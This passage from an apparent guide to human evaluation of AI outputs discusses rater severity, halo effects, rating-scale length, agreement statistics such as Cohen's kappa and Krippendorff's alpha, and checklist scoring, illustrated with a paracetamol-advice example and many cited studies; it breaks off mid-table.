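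Sterna and colleagues took the median of the four students' marks for each reply, which reduces but does not remove the effect of the generous student's marks. If the other three students give a 2 and the generous one gives a 3, the median stays at 2, whereas the mean rises to 2.25. But if the other three give 2, 2 and 3, a 3 instead of a 2 from the generous student raises the median from 2 to 2.5.

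Personal standards like these can be quite stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight fluent English speakers from a university community to rate how similar pairs of AI responses were, from 1 to 5. Each rater saw three of the pairs twice, with the two responses in reverse order the second time and at least 12 other items in between. Across the 24 repeats, raters gave the same mark 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning, and their marks never changed by more than one point. By contrast, two raters' marks for the same pair were more than one point apart in 16% to 22% of cases, depending on the property.

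The numbers are small, and some raters may have remembered their first answer, but the contrast suggests that much of the disagreement came from lasting differences between raters. When raters scored the same items again, they repeated their exact scores most often for similarity of meaning, yet this property had the lowest chance-corrected agreement between raters. For a property like that, adding a second rater is more useful than having the same rater score the items twice.

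### When one impression colours every mark

A physician alarmed by a missing warning in an answer might also mark it down for conciseness and tone without having considered either. Psychologists call this a halo effect. It makes ratings of separate properties look like independent evidence when they partly reflect one general impression.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether formatting affects ratings of overall similarity. They took three pairs of responses that differed in content and edited each pair to share formatting features, such as headings and bullet points. Raters gave these pairs an average of 2.4 for overall similarity, compared with 2.1 for ordinary pairs with little content in common. The researchers read this as tentative evidence that form influences overall judgements.

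Overall similarity includes form, so the higher marks need not be a mistake. A halo would be clearer if matching form had also raised the marks for *meaning*, but those marks were lower for the edited pairs (2.1 against 2.6). The raters had judged overall similarity on one day and the two specific properties on the next, with instructions to ignore form when judging meaning. Three pairs are too few to settle much, but the result is encouraging for organisers who define each property separately.

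An organiser can have physicians rate all the outputs for conciseness before rating any for helpfulness. This adds reading time, but physicians can no longer give one answer similar marks on every criterion in a single pass.

### Which faults cancel between systems

Suppose two physicians, one generous and one strict, both rate the outputs of two systems. The generous physician's marks average 4.2 for system 1 and 3.9 for system 2, and the strict physician's average 3.2 and 2.9. Both put system 1 ahead by 0.3, so their difference in severity doesn't affect the comparison. If the strict physician had rated only system 1 and the generous one only system 2, system 2 would have appeared to lead by 0.7.

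Other faults behave differently, even when the same raters judge equal numbers of outputs from each system:

| Fault | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| One rater is stricter by a fixed amount | Cancels |
| Raters make random slips | Shrinks as ratings accumulate |
| Raters read an anchor differently | Cancels only if the disputed feature is equally common in both systems' outputs |
| Marks crowd at the top | Remains, and hides differences between good systems |
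| A general impression affects every property | Remains if one system makes the better impression |

A rater's generosity can also combine with the upper limit of the scale. If the scale ends at 5, a generous physician who would give one answer a 5 and a better one a 6 has to give both a 5, so the generosity no longer cancels out when the two scores are compared.

*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) shows that random errors in ratings can largely average out. Raters agreed poorly about individual summaries, with an alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.22 for coherence and 0.27 for repetition. But when the researchers split the judgements in half and calculated every system's score from each half, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.96 for coherence and 0.95 for repetition. A study can therefore rank systems reliably with ratings that would be nearly useless for judging a single output.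 This doesn't rule out a bias shared by all the raters, because it would affect both halves equally.

In M-GATE, automated judges scored translations an average of 0.21 points lower than linguists did. Burkert and colleagues point out that a constant offset leaves the ranking of models unchanged. However, the offset differed between groups of languages. It was zero for those with the least text available for training models and about 0.3 points for the others. A comparison between these groups using the judges' scores would therefore make the second look worse, relative to the first, than the linguists thought it was.

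Raters' severity also matters whenever an evaluator reports an absolute result, such as "80% of answers scored 3 or higher". That percentage depends on who gave the marks, even if the ranking of systems does not.

### Why averages assume equal steps

The anchors set the order of the five points but not the distance between them. Anyone who averages the marks assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

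Suppose system 1 gets a 4 for all ten of its answers, while system 2 gets eight 5s and two 1s. The average marks are 4.0 and 4.2. Here are two ways to value the points, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best:

| Mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | System 1 average | System 2 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 75 | 80 |
| Larger steps at the bottom | 0 | 50 | 70 | 85 | 100 | 85 | 80 |

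The second spacing, which puts system 1 ahead, is reasonable if moving from a harmful answer to an incomplete one matters more than removing some padding. In this example, system 1 scores higher whenever a 4 is worth more than 80.

Some results hold however the points on the scale are spaced. An evaluator can compare the share of each system's outputs that scored at least 2, at least 3, at least 4, and 5. If one system's share is equal or higher at every threshold, it cannot rank behind the other under any spacing. Here, system 1 has a larger share of outputs scoring at least 4 (100% against 80%) but a smaller share scoring 5 (0% against 80%), so which system ranks higher depends on the spacing.

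*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* argues that nobody can verify whether a rater perceives the steps of a scale as equal, and that even if the rater does, averaging the scores can reverse their true preference. Rounding alone can cause this reversal. Suppose a rater privately judges every output from system X to be a 3.4, half of system Y's outputs to be a 2.6 and the other half a 3.6. The true averages are 3.4 for X and 3.1 for Y. If the rater can give only whole numbers, X gets all 3s and averages 3, while Y gets equal numbers of 3s and 4s and averages 3.5.

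Averaging across raters can also hide disagreement. In an example from *LLM-Rubric* (2025), one judge disagrees with a statement on a four-point scale and another strongly agrees, so the average is "agree", which neither judge chose. The researchers still expect averages to be useful in practice, alongside the individual ratings.

### How many points to use

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, had 149 people, mostly students, rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person used scales of every length from 2 to 11 points and a scale from 0 to 100, and 129 of them repeated the questionnaire one to three weeks later. The correlation between the two occasions was 0.88 for two points, 0.86 for three, 0.91 for five, 0.93 for seven, and 0.94 for eight and nine, but 0.90 for the scale from 0 to 100. Respondents liked the ten-point scale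 best, closely followed by the seven-point and nine-point scales.

The differences are modest, and the gap between the two-point and five-point scales was not statistically significant. The study measured whether respondents gave the same ratings twice, so someone who was generous both times counted as reliable. Anyone choosing a scale for physicians also needs to know whether different physicians will give the same answer the same mark.

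Other research mostly suggests a similar range. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008) recommend four to seven points in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales* and report little gain beyond seven. *Response Options*, an online summary of the literature, lists one review that favours seven points and another that favours five to eight. However, Preston and Colman describe a 1971 study by Matell and Jacoby, which found that reliability and validity did not depend on the number of points. That would make two points enough.

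*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies automated judges but also reports human ratings. Twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The reliability of their average scores was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 respectively, where 1 is perfect. Averaging twelve people's scores hides most individual differences, and the reliability of a single student's scores works out at about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63. The dip at 0 to 10 may be chance, since there is no obvious reason why that scale should be worse than both a shorter and a longer one. The students could also use fractions on every scale, so the study compared the ranges of the scales more than the number of points on them.

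Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, compared a six-point scale with three other formats. A separate group of 40 crowd workers used each format to judge the readability and coherence of three chatbots' replies in 50 conversations. In two of the other formats, workers gave each reply a number relative to a human-written reply, which had a value of 100 in one format and a computer-generated value in the other. In the third, workers ranked the replies from best to worst.

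The table shows two measures of reliability for each format: agreement, which falls when some raters are stricter than others, and consistency, which is unaffected by such differences. The last column shows the correlation between a format's readability and coherence ratings.

| Format | Agreement (readability, coherence) | Consistency (readability, coherence) | Correlation between the properties |
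|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.59, 0.77 | 0.75, 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Number relative to 100 | 0.95, 0.92 | 0.95, 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Number relative to a computed value | 0.83, 0.81 | 0.83, 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Ranking | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.50 |

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that continuous numbers are more reliable than graded scales or rankings. The case for this is weaker when reliability is measured by consistency instead of agreement, which is fairer when the same raters judge every system. Measured by consistency, the six-point scale does slightly better on coherence than ranking and one of the two continuous formats.

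The workers who gave continuous numbers also barely distinguished readability from coherence. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that the reference value drew both ratings closer to it, though a halo effect may also explain the similarity. Either could make raters agree more without making them better judges of the two properties. The continuous formats took about 43 minutes on average, compared with 33 for the six-point scale.

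Five to seven points is a sensible range for expert ratings of AI outputs, and the evidence gives little reason to prefer one number within it. A good way to test a scale is to try writing its anchors. If an organiser can't describe the difference between a 5 and a 6 on a seven-point helpfulness scale, physicians probably won't agree on it either.

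## Whether experts agree more on yes-or-no answers

Two physicians who rate the same outputs will usually give the same answer more often on a yes-or-no question than on a five-point scale, partly because two options leave fewer ways to differ. To learn whether the yes-or-no question was also clearer, an evaluator has to separate the effect of having fewer options from actual agreement between the physicians.

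### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, pₒ, the share of outputs to which two raters gave the same answer. Raters who guessed would also match sometimes, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater answered at random but in their usual proportions. For yes-or-no answers, it is the chance that both raters say yes plus the chance that both say no.

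Suppose two physicians agree on 84 of 100 outputs. Kappa then depends on how many outputs they pass:

| | Each passes 50 | Each passes 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the output | 42 | 82 |
| Both fail it | 42 | 2 |
| Only one passes it | 16 | 16 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.68 | 0.68 |

When two physicians each pass 90 of 100 outputs, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so 84% agreement is barely better than chance. The low kappa is fair despite the high agreement, because each physician failed ten outputs and only two of those were the same. That small overlap is a concern for anyone relying on them to catch bad answers.

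Randolph's kappa assumes that guessing raters would use all the options equally often. With k options and observed agreement pₒ, it is (pₒ − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), or 2pₒ − 1 for yes-or-no answers. It doesn't fall just because most outputs pass, which helps when comparing groups of outputs with different pass rates. For the same reason, it doesn't reveal that the physicians failed to agree on which outputs to fail. The four counts behind a yes-or-no kappa take up little space in a report, and they show both the overall agreement and the disagreement about which outputs to fail.

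### Near misses and strict raters

In the formula above, a 4 against a 5 counts as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps a larger penalty:

κ_w = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is usually the squared gap between the two marks (quadratic weighting) or the gap itself (linear weighting). Suppose two physicians each mark 80 outputs from 1 to 5, with these results:

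| | Second physician: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First physician: 1** | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 11 |

The two experts gave the same mark to 40 outputs and differed by one point on the other 40. Each used all five points 16 times, so chance agreement is 20% and unweighted kappa is (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.38. The average squared gap between their marks is 0.5, against 4 for marks paired at random, so quadratic kappa is 1 − 0.5/4, or 0.88. Linear kappa is 0.69. A paper could report any of the three for the same marks. If the experts had differed by two points on those 40 outputs, unweighted kappa would still be 0.38, but quadratic kappa would drop to 0.50.

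Researchers can also change the agreement figure by redefining a match. In *DIYHealth Suite* (2026), five clinical experts ranked six outputs per question, and two ranks counted as agreeing if they were no more than one place apart. Ranks drawn at random would meet that standard 44% of the time, compared with 17% for an exact match. Most of the resulting kappas were between 0.61 and 0.80, which a widely used guideline labels "substantial", but that label would mean something quite different if only exact matches counted.

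Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings and accepts any penalty:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between marks that different raters gave the same output. Dₑ is the average disagreement between marks drawn from the whole pool, regardless of who gave them or to which output. For the 80 outputs above, alpha with squared gaps is 0.88, the same as quadratic kappa.

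Alpha and quadratic kappa diverge when one rater is stricter. Suppose one physician gives every output a 4 and another gives every output a 2, so the squared gap is always 4. Half of the pooled marks are 4s and half are 2s, so two drawn at random have an average squared gap of about 2. Alpha is then about 1 − 4/2, or −1, whereas quadratic kappa is 0.

Weighting disagreements by size matters most when raters often choose neighbouring points. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) had three people score a student-policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. Their unweighted kappa was lower than their alpha for ordered points, mainly because they often split between 1 and 2 on correctness.

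Chance-corrected agreement falls on graded scales too when most of the marks are the same. In the study of simulated delusions, Sterna and colleagues calculated alpha separately for each language model. It ranged from 0.84 to below zero, and the negative values belonged to four models that almost always got the lowest mark, even though the raters agreed most about those four.

Some researchers therefore use Gwet's AC1, or AC2 for ordered scales, which are less sensitive to lopsided answers. These statistics can seem to overstate agreement. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators marked a language model's summaries of legal issues from 1 to 5, and most marks were near the top. They gave the same mark for how generally the model had phrased an issue only 64% of the time, but AC2 was 0.93.

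### Why fewer options produce more matches

If an evaluator merges points on a scale, scores that matched still match, and some that differed become equal. In the example with 80 outputs, the evaluator might count a 4 or 5 as a pass. The physicians then disagree only about the 10 outputs that one scored 3 and the other scored 4. Agreement rises from 50% to 87.5%, although neither physician has changed a score.

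Correcting for chance removes only part of this effect. Suppose two physicians' underlying impressions follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.7, and each physician says yes to the better half of the outputs. The chance that their answers match is ½ + arcsin(0.7)/π, or 75%. Since chance agreement is 50%, kappa works out as

κ = (2/π) × arcsin(0.7) ≈ 0.49

which is also the correlation between their yes-or-no answers. The same impressions on a five-point scale with ideally placed points give these results:

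| | Five points | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 42% | 75% |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Although their opinions are identical in both columns, the physicians seem to agree twice as well on yes-or-no answers as on the five-point scale when agreement is measured by unweighted kappa. Quadratic kappa shows better agreement on the five-point scale.

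Agreement also depends on the threshold for passing an output. If each physician passed 90% of outputs instead of half, their yes-or-no answers would match 89% of the time, but kappa would fall to about 0.41.

For ordered ratings, the fairest comparison is probably between quadratic kappa on the scale and ordinary kappa on the yes-or-no question. Both equal the correlation between the raters' answers when the raters give each answer as often as one another. If the same impressions lie behind both sets of answers, kappa should be lower on the yes-or-no question. For it to reach 0.65, the physicians' impressions would have to correlate at about 0.85 instead of 0.7. If the yes-or-no question scores higher than the scale even so, the most likely reason is that the raters understood it in more similar ways.

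### Scales collapsed afterwards

When researchers collect graded ratings and then reduce them to two categories, any gain in agreement comes from merging the scores, because the raters' question hasn't changed. *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026) reports a large gain of this kind. Raters scored political statements from −2 to 2 for how much each statement relied on evidence and on intuition. On average, 49% of raters chose the most common score for evidence and 51% for intuition. After the researchers converted the scores to binary labels, both figures were 72%.

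But with five raters and two options, at least three raters must agree, so the figure cannot fall below 60%. Five raters answering at random would average 69% with two options and 46% on a five-point scale. By this measure, the raters agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance in both formats.

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) altered the internal activity of Minerva-7B, an Italian language model, to see whether it would stop repeating a falsehood planted in the question. Two people then labelled 25 new answers as corrected, partly corrected, unchanged, degraded or already correct. They chose the same label for 68% of the answers. When the researchers merged the five labels into "corrected" and "not corrected", agreement rose to 84%.

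| Pair of raters | Kappa, five labels | Kappa, corrected or not |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| A person and a language model | 0.42 | 0.76 |

(One passage of the paper gives the two people's kappa for five labels as 0.45.)

Kappa rose for both pairs, as expected from merging the labels alone. The two people agreed more closely than the person and the language model did on the five labels, but less closely on the binary ones. Davide and Collovà explain that the language model used only three of the five labels, so it missed finer distinctions that people drew. However, they also renamed a confusing label between the rounds, which may have helped the two people agree. With 25 answers, the gap between 0.68 and 0.76 amounts to about one answer.

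Davide and Collovà sensibly based their main result on the binary labels because the finer ones weren't reliable. But this doesn't show how well the raters would have agreed if asked only whether each answer was corrected.

### Questions asked as yes or no

Physicians can agree fairly well when the original question is binary. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians to mark five language models' answers to 200 medical questions as correct or incorrect, or to abstain if they lacked the expertise. The physicians saw a reference answer but did not discuss or practise the task together beforehand. Pairs of physicians agreed 84% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.61 and a mean alpha of 0.60.

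The results for two of the models show the effect of lopsided answers:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 89% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.78 | 0.66 |

Only 14% of the smaller model's answers were correct, so physicians could often agree by marking nearly everything incorrect. Across the full set of 3,800 questions, 43% of the larger model's answers were correct.

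These figures leave out abstentions. In the full set, the median physician abstained on about 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest. The agreement figures therefore over-represent answers that physicians felt able to judge.

The same physicians agreed much less about whether a question was easy, medium or hard, with an alpha of 0.21. The difference can't be credited to the binary format, because a reference answer helps settle what is correct, while difficulty depends partly on what each physician knows.

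A similar problem affects comparisons between yes-or-no questions and choices between two outputs. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), people talked to language models and recorded which behaviours and responses they preferred. Three non-expert annotators later read seven of the conversations and tried to predict those preferences. Pairs of annotators agreed on 71% to 77% of the yes-or-no questions (kappas of 0.38 to 0.51) and on 49% to 63% of the choices between two responses (kappas of −0.02 to 0.23).

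The yes-or-no questions were mostly about specific behaviours, such as asking a follow-up question, while the comparisons included broader questions, such as which response felt more supportive. People's preferences between responses may also be unstable. One annotator had been the original participant in one of the conversations. Weeks later, they matched 80% of their own yes-or-no answers but only 60% of their comparisons. One conversation is very little evidence, and comparisons don't always produce such low agreement. In *PsyAgent* (2026), three raters who chose between the dialogues in 90 pairs reached an alpha of 0.52.

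The study that comes closest to testing yes-or-no questions against scales is by Shah, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *TN-Eval*. Nine licensed therapists judged notes on 50 therapy conversations, with one note by a human therapist and two by language models for each conversation. Two therapists rated every note independently. They marked its completeness, conciseness and faithfulness from 1 to 5, and also answered narrower questions:

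- **Completeness:** does the note cover each item on a list that therapists helped to write, such as the client's symptoms?
- **Conciseness:** does each sentence contribute to an item on the list, or is it unnecessary?
- **Faithfulness:** does the therapy transcript support each sentence, and if not, did the writer invent or misinterpret something?

| Property | Alpha, specific questions | Alpha, five-point scale |
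|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Conciseness | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Faithfulness | 0.62 | 0.18 |

These are large differences. The low figures for conciseness and faithfulness may partly reflect crowding, because average marks on those scales were between 4.3 and 4.9. Crowding can't explain the result for completeness, where the averages ran from 2.9 to 4.0. The mean squared gap between the two therapists' completeness marks was 2.7, so they typically differed by more than one and a half points.

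But besides changing the number of possible answers, Shah and colleagues gave the therapists a definition of completeness and had them look for one thing at a time. Agreement about items is also easier than agreement about whole notes if some items appear in almost every note and others in almost none. The results, like those from ABC-Eval, a method for judging chatbots, support asking specific questions. They don't show that "Is this note complete?" would have produced more agreement than a mark from 1 to 5.

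Agreement also varies widely between properties when the format stays the same. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judging emotional support from language models had a quadratic kappa of 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a median of 0.58 among experts for 21 aspects of empathy. In CQA-EVAL too, physicians' agreement depended on the property they judged. Comparing the German physicians' 0.61 for correctness with the 0.58 for empathy therefore gives almost no evidence about the two formats.

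### Agreement on the wrong answer

Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. If three patients don't know why the missing warning about cold remedies matters, they might all rate answer C as highly as answer B, and agree more closely than three physicians would.

An organiser can also raise agreement by replacing a hard question with an easy one. Experts would almost never disagree on "Does the answer have fewer than 60 words?", but it is a poor test of conciseness, since some patients need 100 words. Specific questions like those in *TN-Eval* carry the same risk. If the list leaves out something important, two therapists can agree that a note covers everything on the list even if the note is seriously incomplete.

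The therapists' judgements of faithfulness show how much the choice of question can matter:

| Writer of the note | Average mark from 1 to 5 | Sentences without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human therapist | 4.43 | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.68 | 69% |
| Mistral Large V2 | 4.90 | 72% |

The human notes scored lowest on the scale but highest, by a wide margin, in the sentence-by-sentence check. Shah and colleagues suspect that the models' fluent writing biased the therapists. The sentence check is more credible because therapists had to find the passage in the transcript that supported each sentence. It would be more credible for that reason even if therapists had agreed with each other equally under both methods.

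To test validity, an evaluator needs a standard other than agreement between raters. JudgmentBench, for example, uses outputs constructed to differ in quality. High agreement can't replace such a test, but very low agreement is still a warning, because two physicians whose answers are almost unrelated can't both be measuring the same thing accurately.

### When disagreement is worth keeping

Some disagreements come from unclear wording, which an organiser should fix. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters judged how easy it was to obtain and use various AI models for analysing maps and satellite images. They disagreed mainly over whether to rate a model's access as level 2 or level 3. One consistently gave level 3 to models that came with both a software package and a demonstration, while the other gave some of them level 2. They discussed and clarified the boundary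 before the full study.

Other disagreements reflect different professional standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists marked 360 language model responses to messages about mental health. They used eight five-point scales with detailed anchors, after a 90-minute session in which they practised and discussed their marks. Agreement was still poor, with intraclass correlations between 0.09 and 0.30. This measure estimates how much of the variation in marks reflects differences between the responses.

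The lowest figure was for boundaries, or how clearly a response conveyed the AI's limitations. One psychiatrist, called C in the paper, gave 92% of the responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A gave a 4. In interviews, C explained that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

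Alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues read as a sign that some psychiatrists scored low when others scored high. But a fixed difference in strictness alone can produce a negative alpha, as in the example of the physicians who gave only 4s or only 2s. The intraclass correlation was slightly positive, so the psychiatrists had different thresholds and weren't ranking the responses in opposite orders.

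Psychiatrists A and C would still have disagreed if they had been asked a yes-or-no question about adequate boundaries, with A passing many responses that C failed. Averaging their marks (a mean of 3.8 for A and 2.1 for C) would only hide the disagreement. An organiser would learn more by asking whether the response states that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. Both psychiatrists could probably answer those questions the same way, but somebody would still have to decide whether a response must state that it comes from an AI.

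Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such disagreements. That seems too strong for boundaries, where the instructions could have specified whether a reminder was necessary. But they are right that writing this instruction means choosing between two defensible clinical positions, and the choice can matter a great deal. The psychiatrists' marks differed more for responses about suicidal thoughts than for those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

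A single rater may also consider both answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that forcing a choice permanently discards this information. Suppose half of a group of physicians say that answer C is concise. The data would look the same whether every physician was sure of their answer or they all saw that it depends on the definition of conciseness and chose at random.

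Guerdan and colleagues studied 11 rating tasks that used human ratings to select an automated judge. In a task about toxic comments, the judge that scored best against forced-choice ratings was 30% worse at matching human decisions than the judge that was actually best. They suggest letting raters select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it when both yes and no are reasonable. This "maybe" needs a separate button from "don't know".

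An organiser can often tell a slip from a difference in standards by showing each expert some outputs twice and asking for reasons when experts disagree. An expert who reverses their answer the second time has probably made a slip or found the output borderline. If the expert gives the same answer and reason both times, the organiser should keep the answer, and can report a separate pass rate for each standard instead of an average.

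## Splitting a property into several yes-or-no questions

A *checklist*, a set of specific yes-or-no questions whose answers add up to a score, keeps some of the detail that a single yes-or-no question loses. The therapists in *TN-Eval* agreed with each other much more on questions of this kind than on marks from 1 to 5.

### A checklist for helpfulness

To build a checklist, the organiser works out what a helpful answer to this request has to do, then turns each requirement into a question that a physician can answer by looking at the text. Each question carries points, and the score is the share of the available points that the output earns. For the paracetamol request, the checklist might look like this:

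| Question | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer give the correct dose? | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it give the correct daily limit? | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it warn that other medicines may contain paracetamol? | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Can the patient find the dose at a glance? | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| **Score out of 10** | | **9** | **10** | **7** |

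The total ranks the three answers in the same order as the physician's marks from 1 to 5, and the results on individual questions show why A and C fell short. All three answers get the same result on each of the first two questions, but those questions would catch an answer with a wrong figure.

Adding up several answers also reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If a physician answers one question in ten wrongly, a score based on a single yes-or-no question will be completely wrong 10% of the time. With ten equally weighted questions, the physician makes one mistake on average, which moves the score by a tenth of its range. This is Likert's argument for using several statements, and it fails if a halo effect pushes all the mistakes in the same direction.

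A physician who rates helpfulness from 1 to 5 has to decide how much a missing warning matters compared with six paragraphs of padding, and another physician may decide differently. With a checklist of yes-or-no questions, whoever writes the checklist sets the weight of each question for all raters. Raters then have less to disagree about, but a badly chosen weight distorts every score.

### A checklist for conciseness

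The checklist below uses the narrow definition of conciseness, the absence of wasted words, and every no earns a point.

| Question | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer say anything twice? | no | no | no |
| Does it open or close with remarks that tell the patient nothing? | no | no | no |
| Could you cut at least one sentence without losing anything the patient needs? | yes | no | no |
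| Could you cut at least a quarter of it? | yes | no | no |
| Could you cut at least half of it? | yes | no | no |
| **Score out of 5** | **2** | **5** | **5** |

The last three questions test for the same fault at three different thresholds. Without them, one unnecessary sentence would lower the score as much as six unnecessary paragraphs. If B had two extra sentences on the drug's history, a physician could cut two of its five sentences, or 40%, and B would score 3. A five-point scale works in much the same way, with four thresholds in one question.

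The organiser could instead ask whether the patient needs each sentence, much as physicians rated answers sentence by sentence in CQA-EVAL. If A had 30 sentences and the patient needed three, A would score 10%. This is a finer measurement, but it takes longer.

Checklist questions are often too broad. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of Chinese medical test cases, includes 73 general criteria for physicians to draw on when writing questions for a particular case. One criterion is whether the system avoids redundant, off-topic or repetitive content, so an answer of "no" could refer to any of these faults.

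### How the scoring rules change the result

A fourth answer, D, is identical to B except that it gives twice the correct daily limit. The table shows how the four answers score on the helpfulness checklist under five sets of rules.

| Scoring rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question counts equally | 75% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Points of 3, 3, 3 and 1 | 90% | 100% | 70% | 70% |
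| The same, minus 8 points for advice that could cause an overdose | 90% | 100% | 70% | −10% |
| The same points, but a no to any of the first three questions gives 0 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The same points, plus two more questions about the warning, worth 3 each | 94% | 100% | 44% | 81% |

With equal weights, an answer with too much padding (A) ties with one that could poison the patient (D). Weighting the questions 3, 3, 3 and 1 puts A ahead, but D still earns 70%, because its correct dose and clear layout make up for the dangerous limit. Negative points solve this by making an error worse than an omission. They work best for things that an answer shouldn't do. If an answer earned 3 points for including the warning and lost 3 for leaving it out, an answer without the warning would score 6 points lower than the same answer with it.

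The rule in the fourth row makes some questions essential, so passing other questions cannot make up for failing one of these. This suits a hospital that would never show C to a patient. But the rule also gives C and D the same result, so a developer who corrected everything in D except its daily limit would see no progress. An organiser can avoid this by reporting both the share of outputs that pass all the essential questions and the average score.

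The last row adds "Does the answer mention cold remedies?" and "Does it say that paracetamol is an ingredient in other products?" Both sound reasonable, but they repeat the third question, so the warning now accounts for 9 of the 16 points. D scores nearly twice as high as C, although it is more dangerous. Overlaps like this are easy to create by accident when several experts contribute questions.

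*Prosa* (2026), which evaluates language models on Portuguese conversations, describes a procedure for refining automated judges' criteria by splitting coarse ones, removing overlapping ones and flagging those that favour a weak model's answers over better ones. Organisers can use a similar check with human raters. If a weaker answer passes a question that a better one fails, either the question is badly worded or the better answer has a fault that nobody had noticed.

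Evidence on how much weights matter comes from medical schools, which test students in objective structured clinical examinations (OSCEs). Students perform a clinical task at each of several stations, and an examiner marks them against a checklist. In *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020) recalculated the results of a 13-station final-year examination using simpler weights. This changed the result for eight students, or 3% of the total. The researchers assume that about a tenth of students are borderline, in which case eight students would equal around 30% of that group.

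The simpler scheme also removed partial credit, so weights alone may not explain all eight changes. Homer and colleagues cite earlier research which found that weights make little difference to overall pass rates. Their own result is compatible with this, because five of the eight students passed only under the simple scheme and three only under the original one, so the total number of passes differed by only two. Exact weights probably matter less when an evaluator compares the average scores of two systems than when they have to decide whether a particular answer is safe to release.

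### Sixteen questions about every reply

The most thorough comparison of yes-or-no questions with other formats is Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*. They tested their own method, ABC-Eval, on four chatbots that were among the best of late 2021. Students held 400 conversations with the chatbots, 100 with each, averaging about 30 turns. Trained annotators, who were not experts in any of the subjects discussed, then judged the conversations in four ways:

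- **ABC-Eval:** for every chatbot turn, does it show each of 16 behaviours, such as contradicting itself, ignoring the user or getting a fact wrong?
- **Turn ratings:** how good is every chatbot turn, from 1 to 5, on each of eight properties, such as relevance and consistency?
- **Dialogue ratings:** how good is the whole conversation, from 1 to 5, on the same eight properties?
- **Comparisons:** which of two conversations is better on each property, with "neither" allowed?

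A second annotator judged 100 of the conversations to measure agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was higher for most of the 16 behaviours than for most of the ratings and comparisons. Agreement was similar for ratings and comparisons, except on overall quality, where annotators agreed more when comparing two conversations than when giving ratings.

Finch and colleagues then tested how well each method predicted the overall quality marks and preferences of the students who had talked to the chatbots. They used the students' judgements so that the same person never supplied both the prediction and the answer. Behaviours related to empathy, relevance and consistency were generally better predictors than ratings or comparisons of the matching properties, and violations of common sense were among the strongest predictors. Together, the 16 behaviours explained more of the variation in quality than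 any other method's judgements, although the other methods covered only seven properties once overall quality was excluded.

For each question, the researchers also counted how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots had scores that differed at the 5% significance level, using 32 conversations per chatbot. The middle column of the table gives the average count per question for each method.

| Method | Pairs told apart, out of 6 | Median minutes per dialogue |
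|---|---|---|
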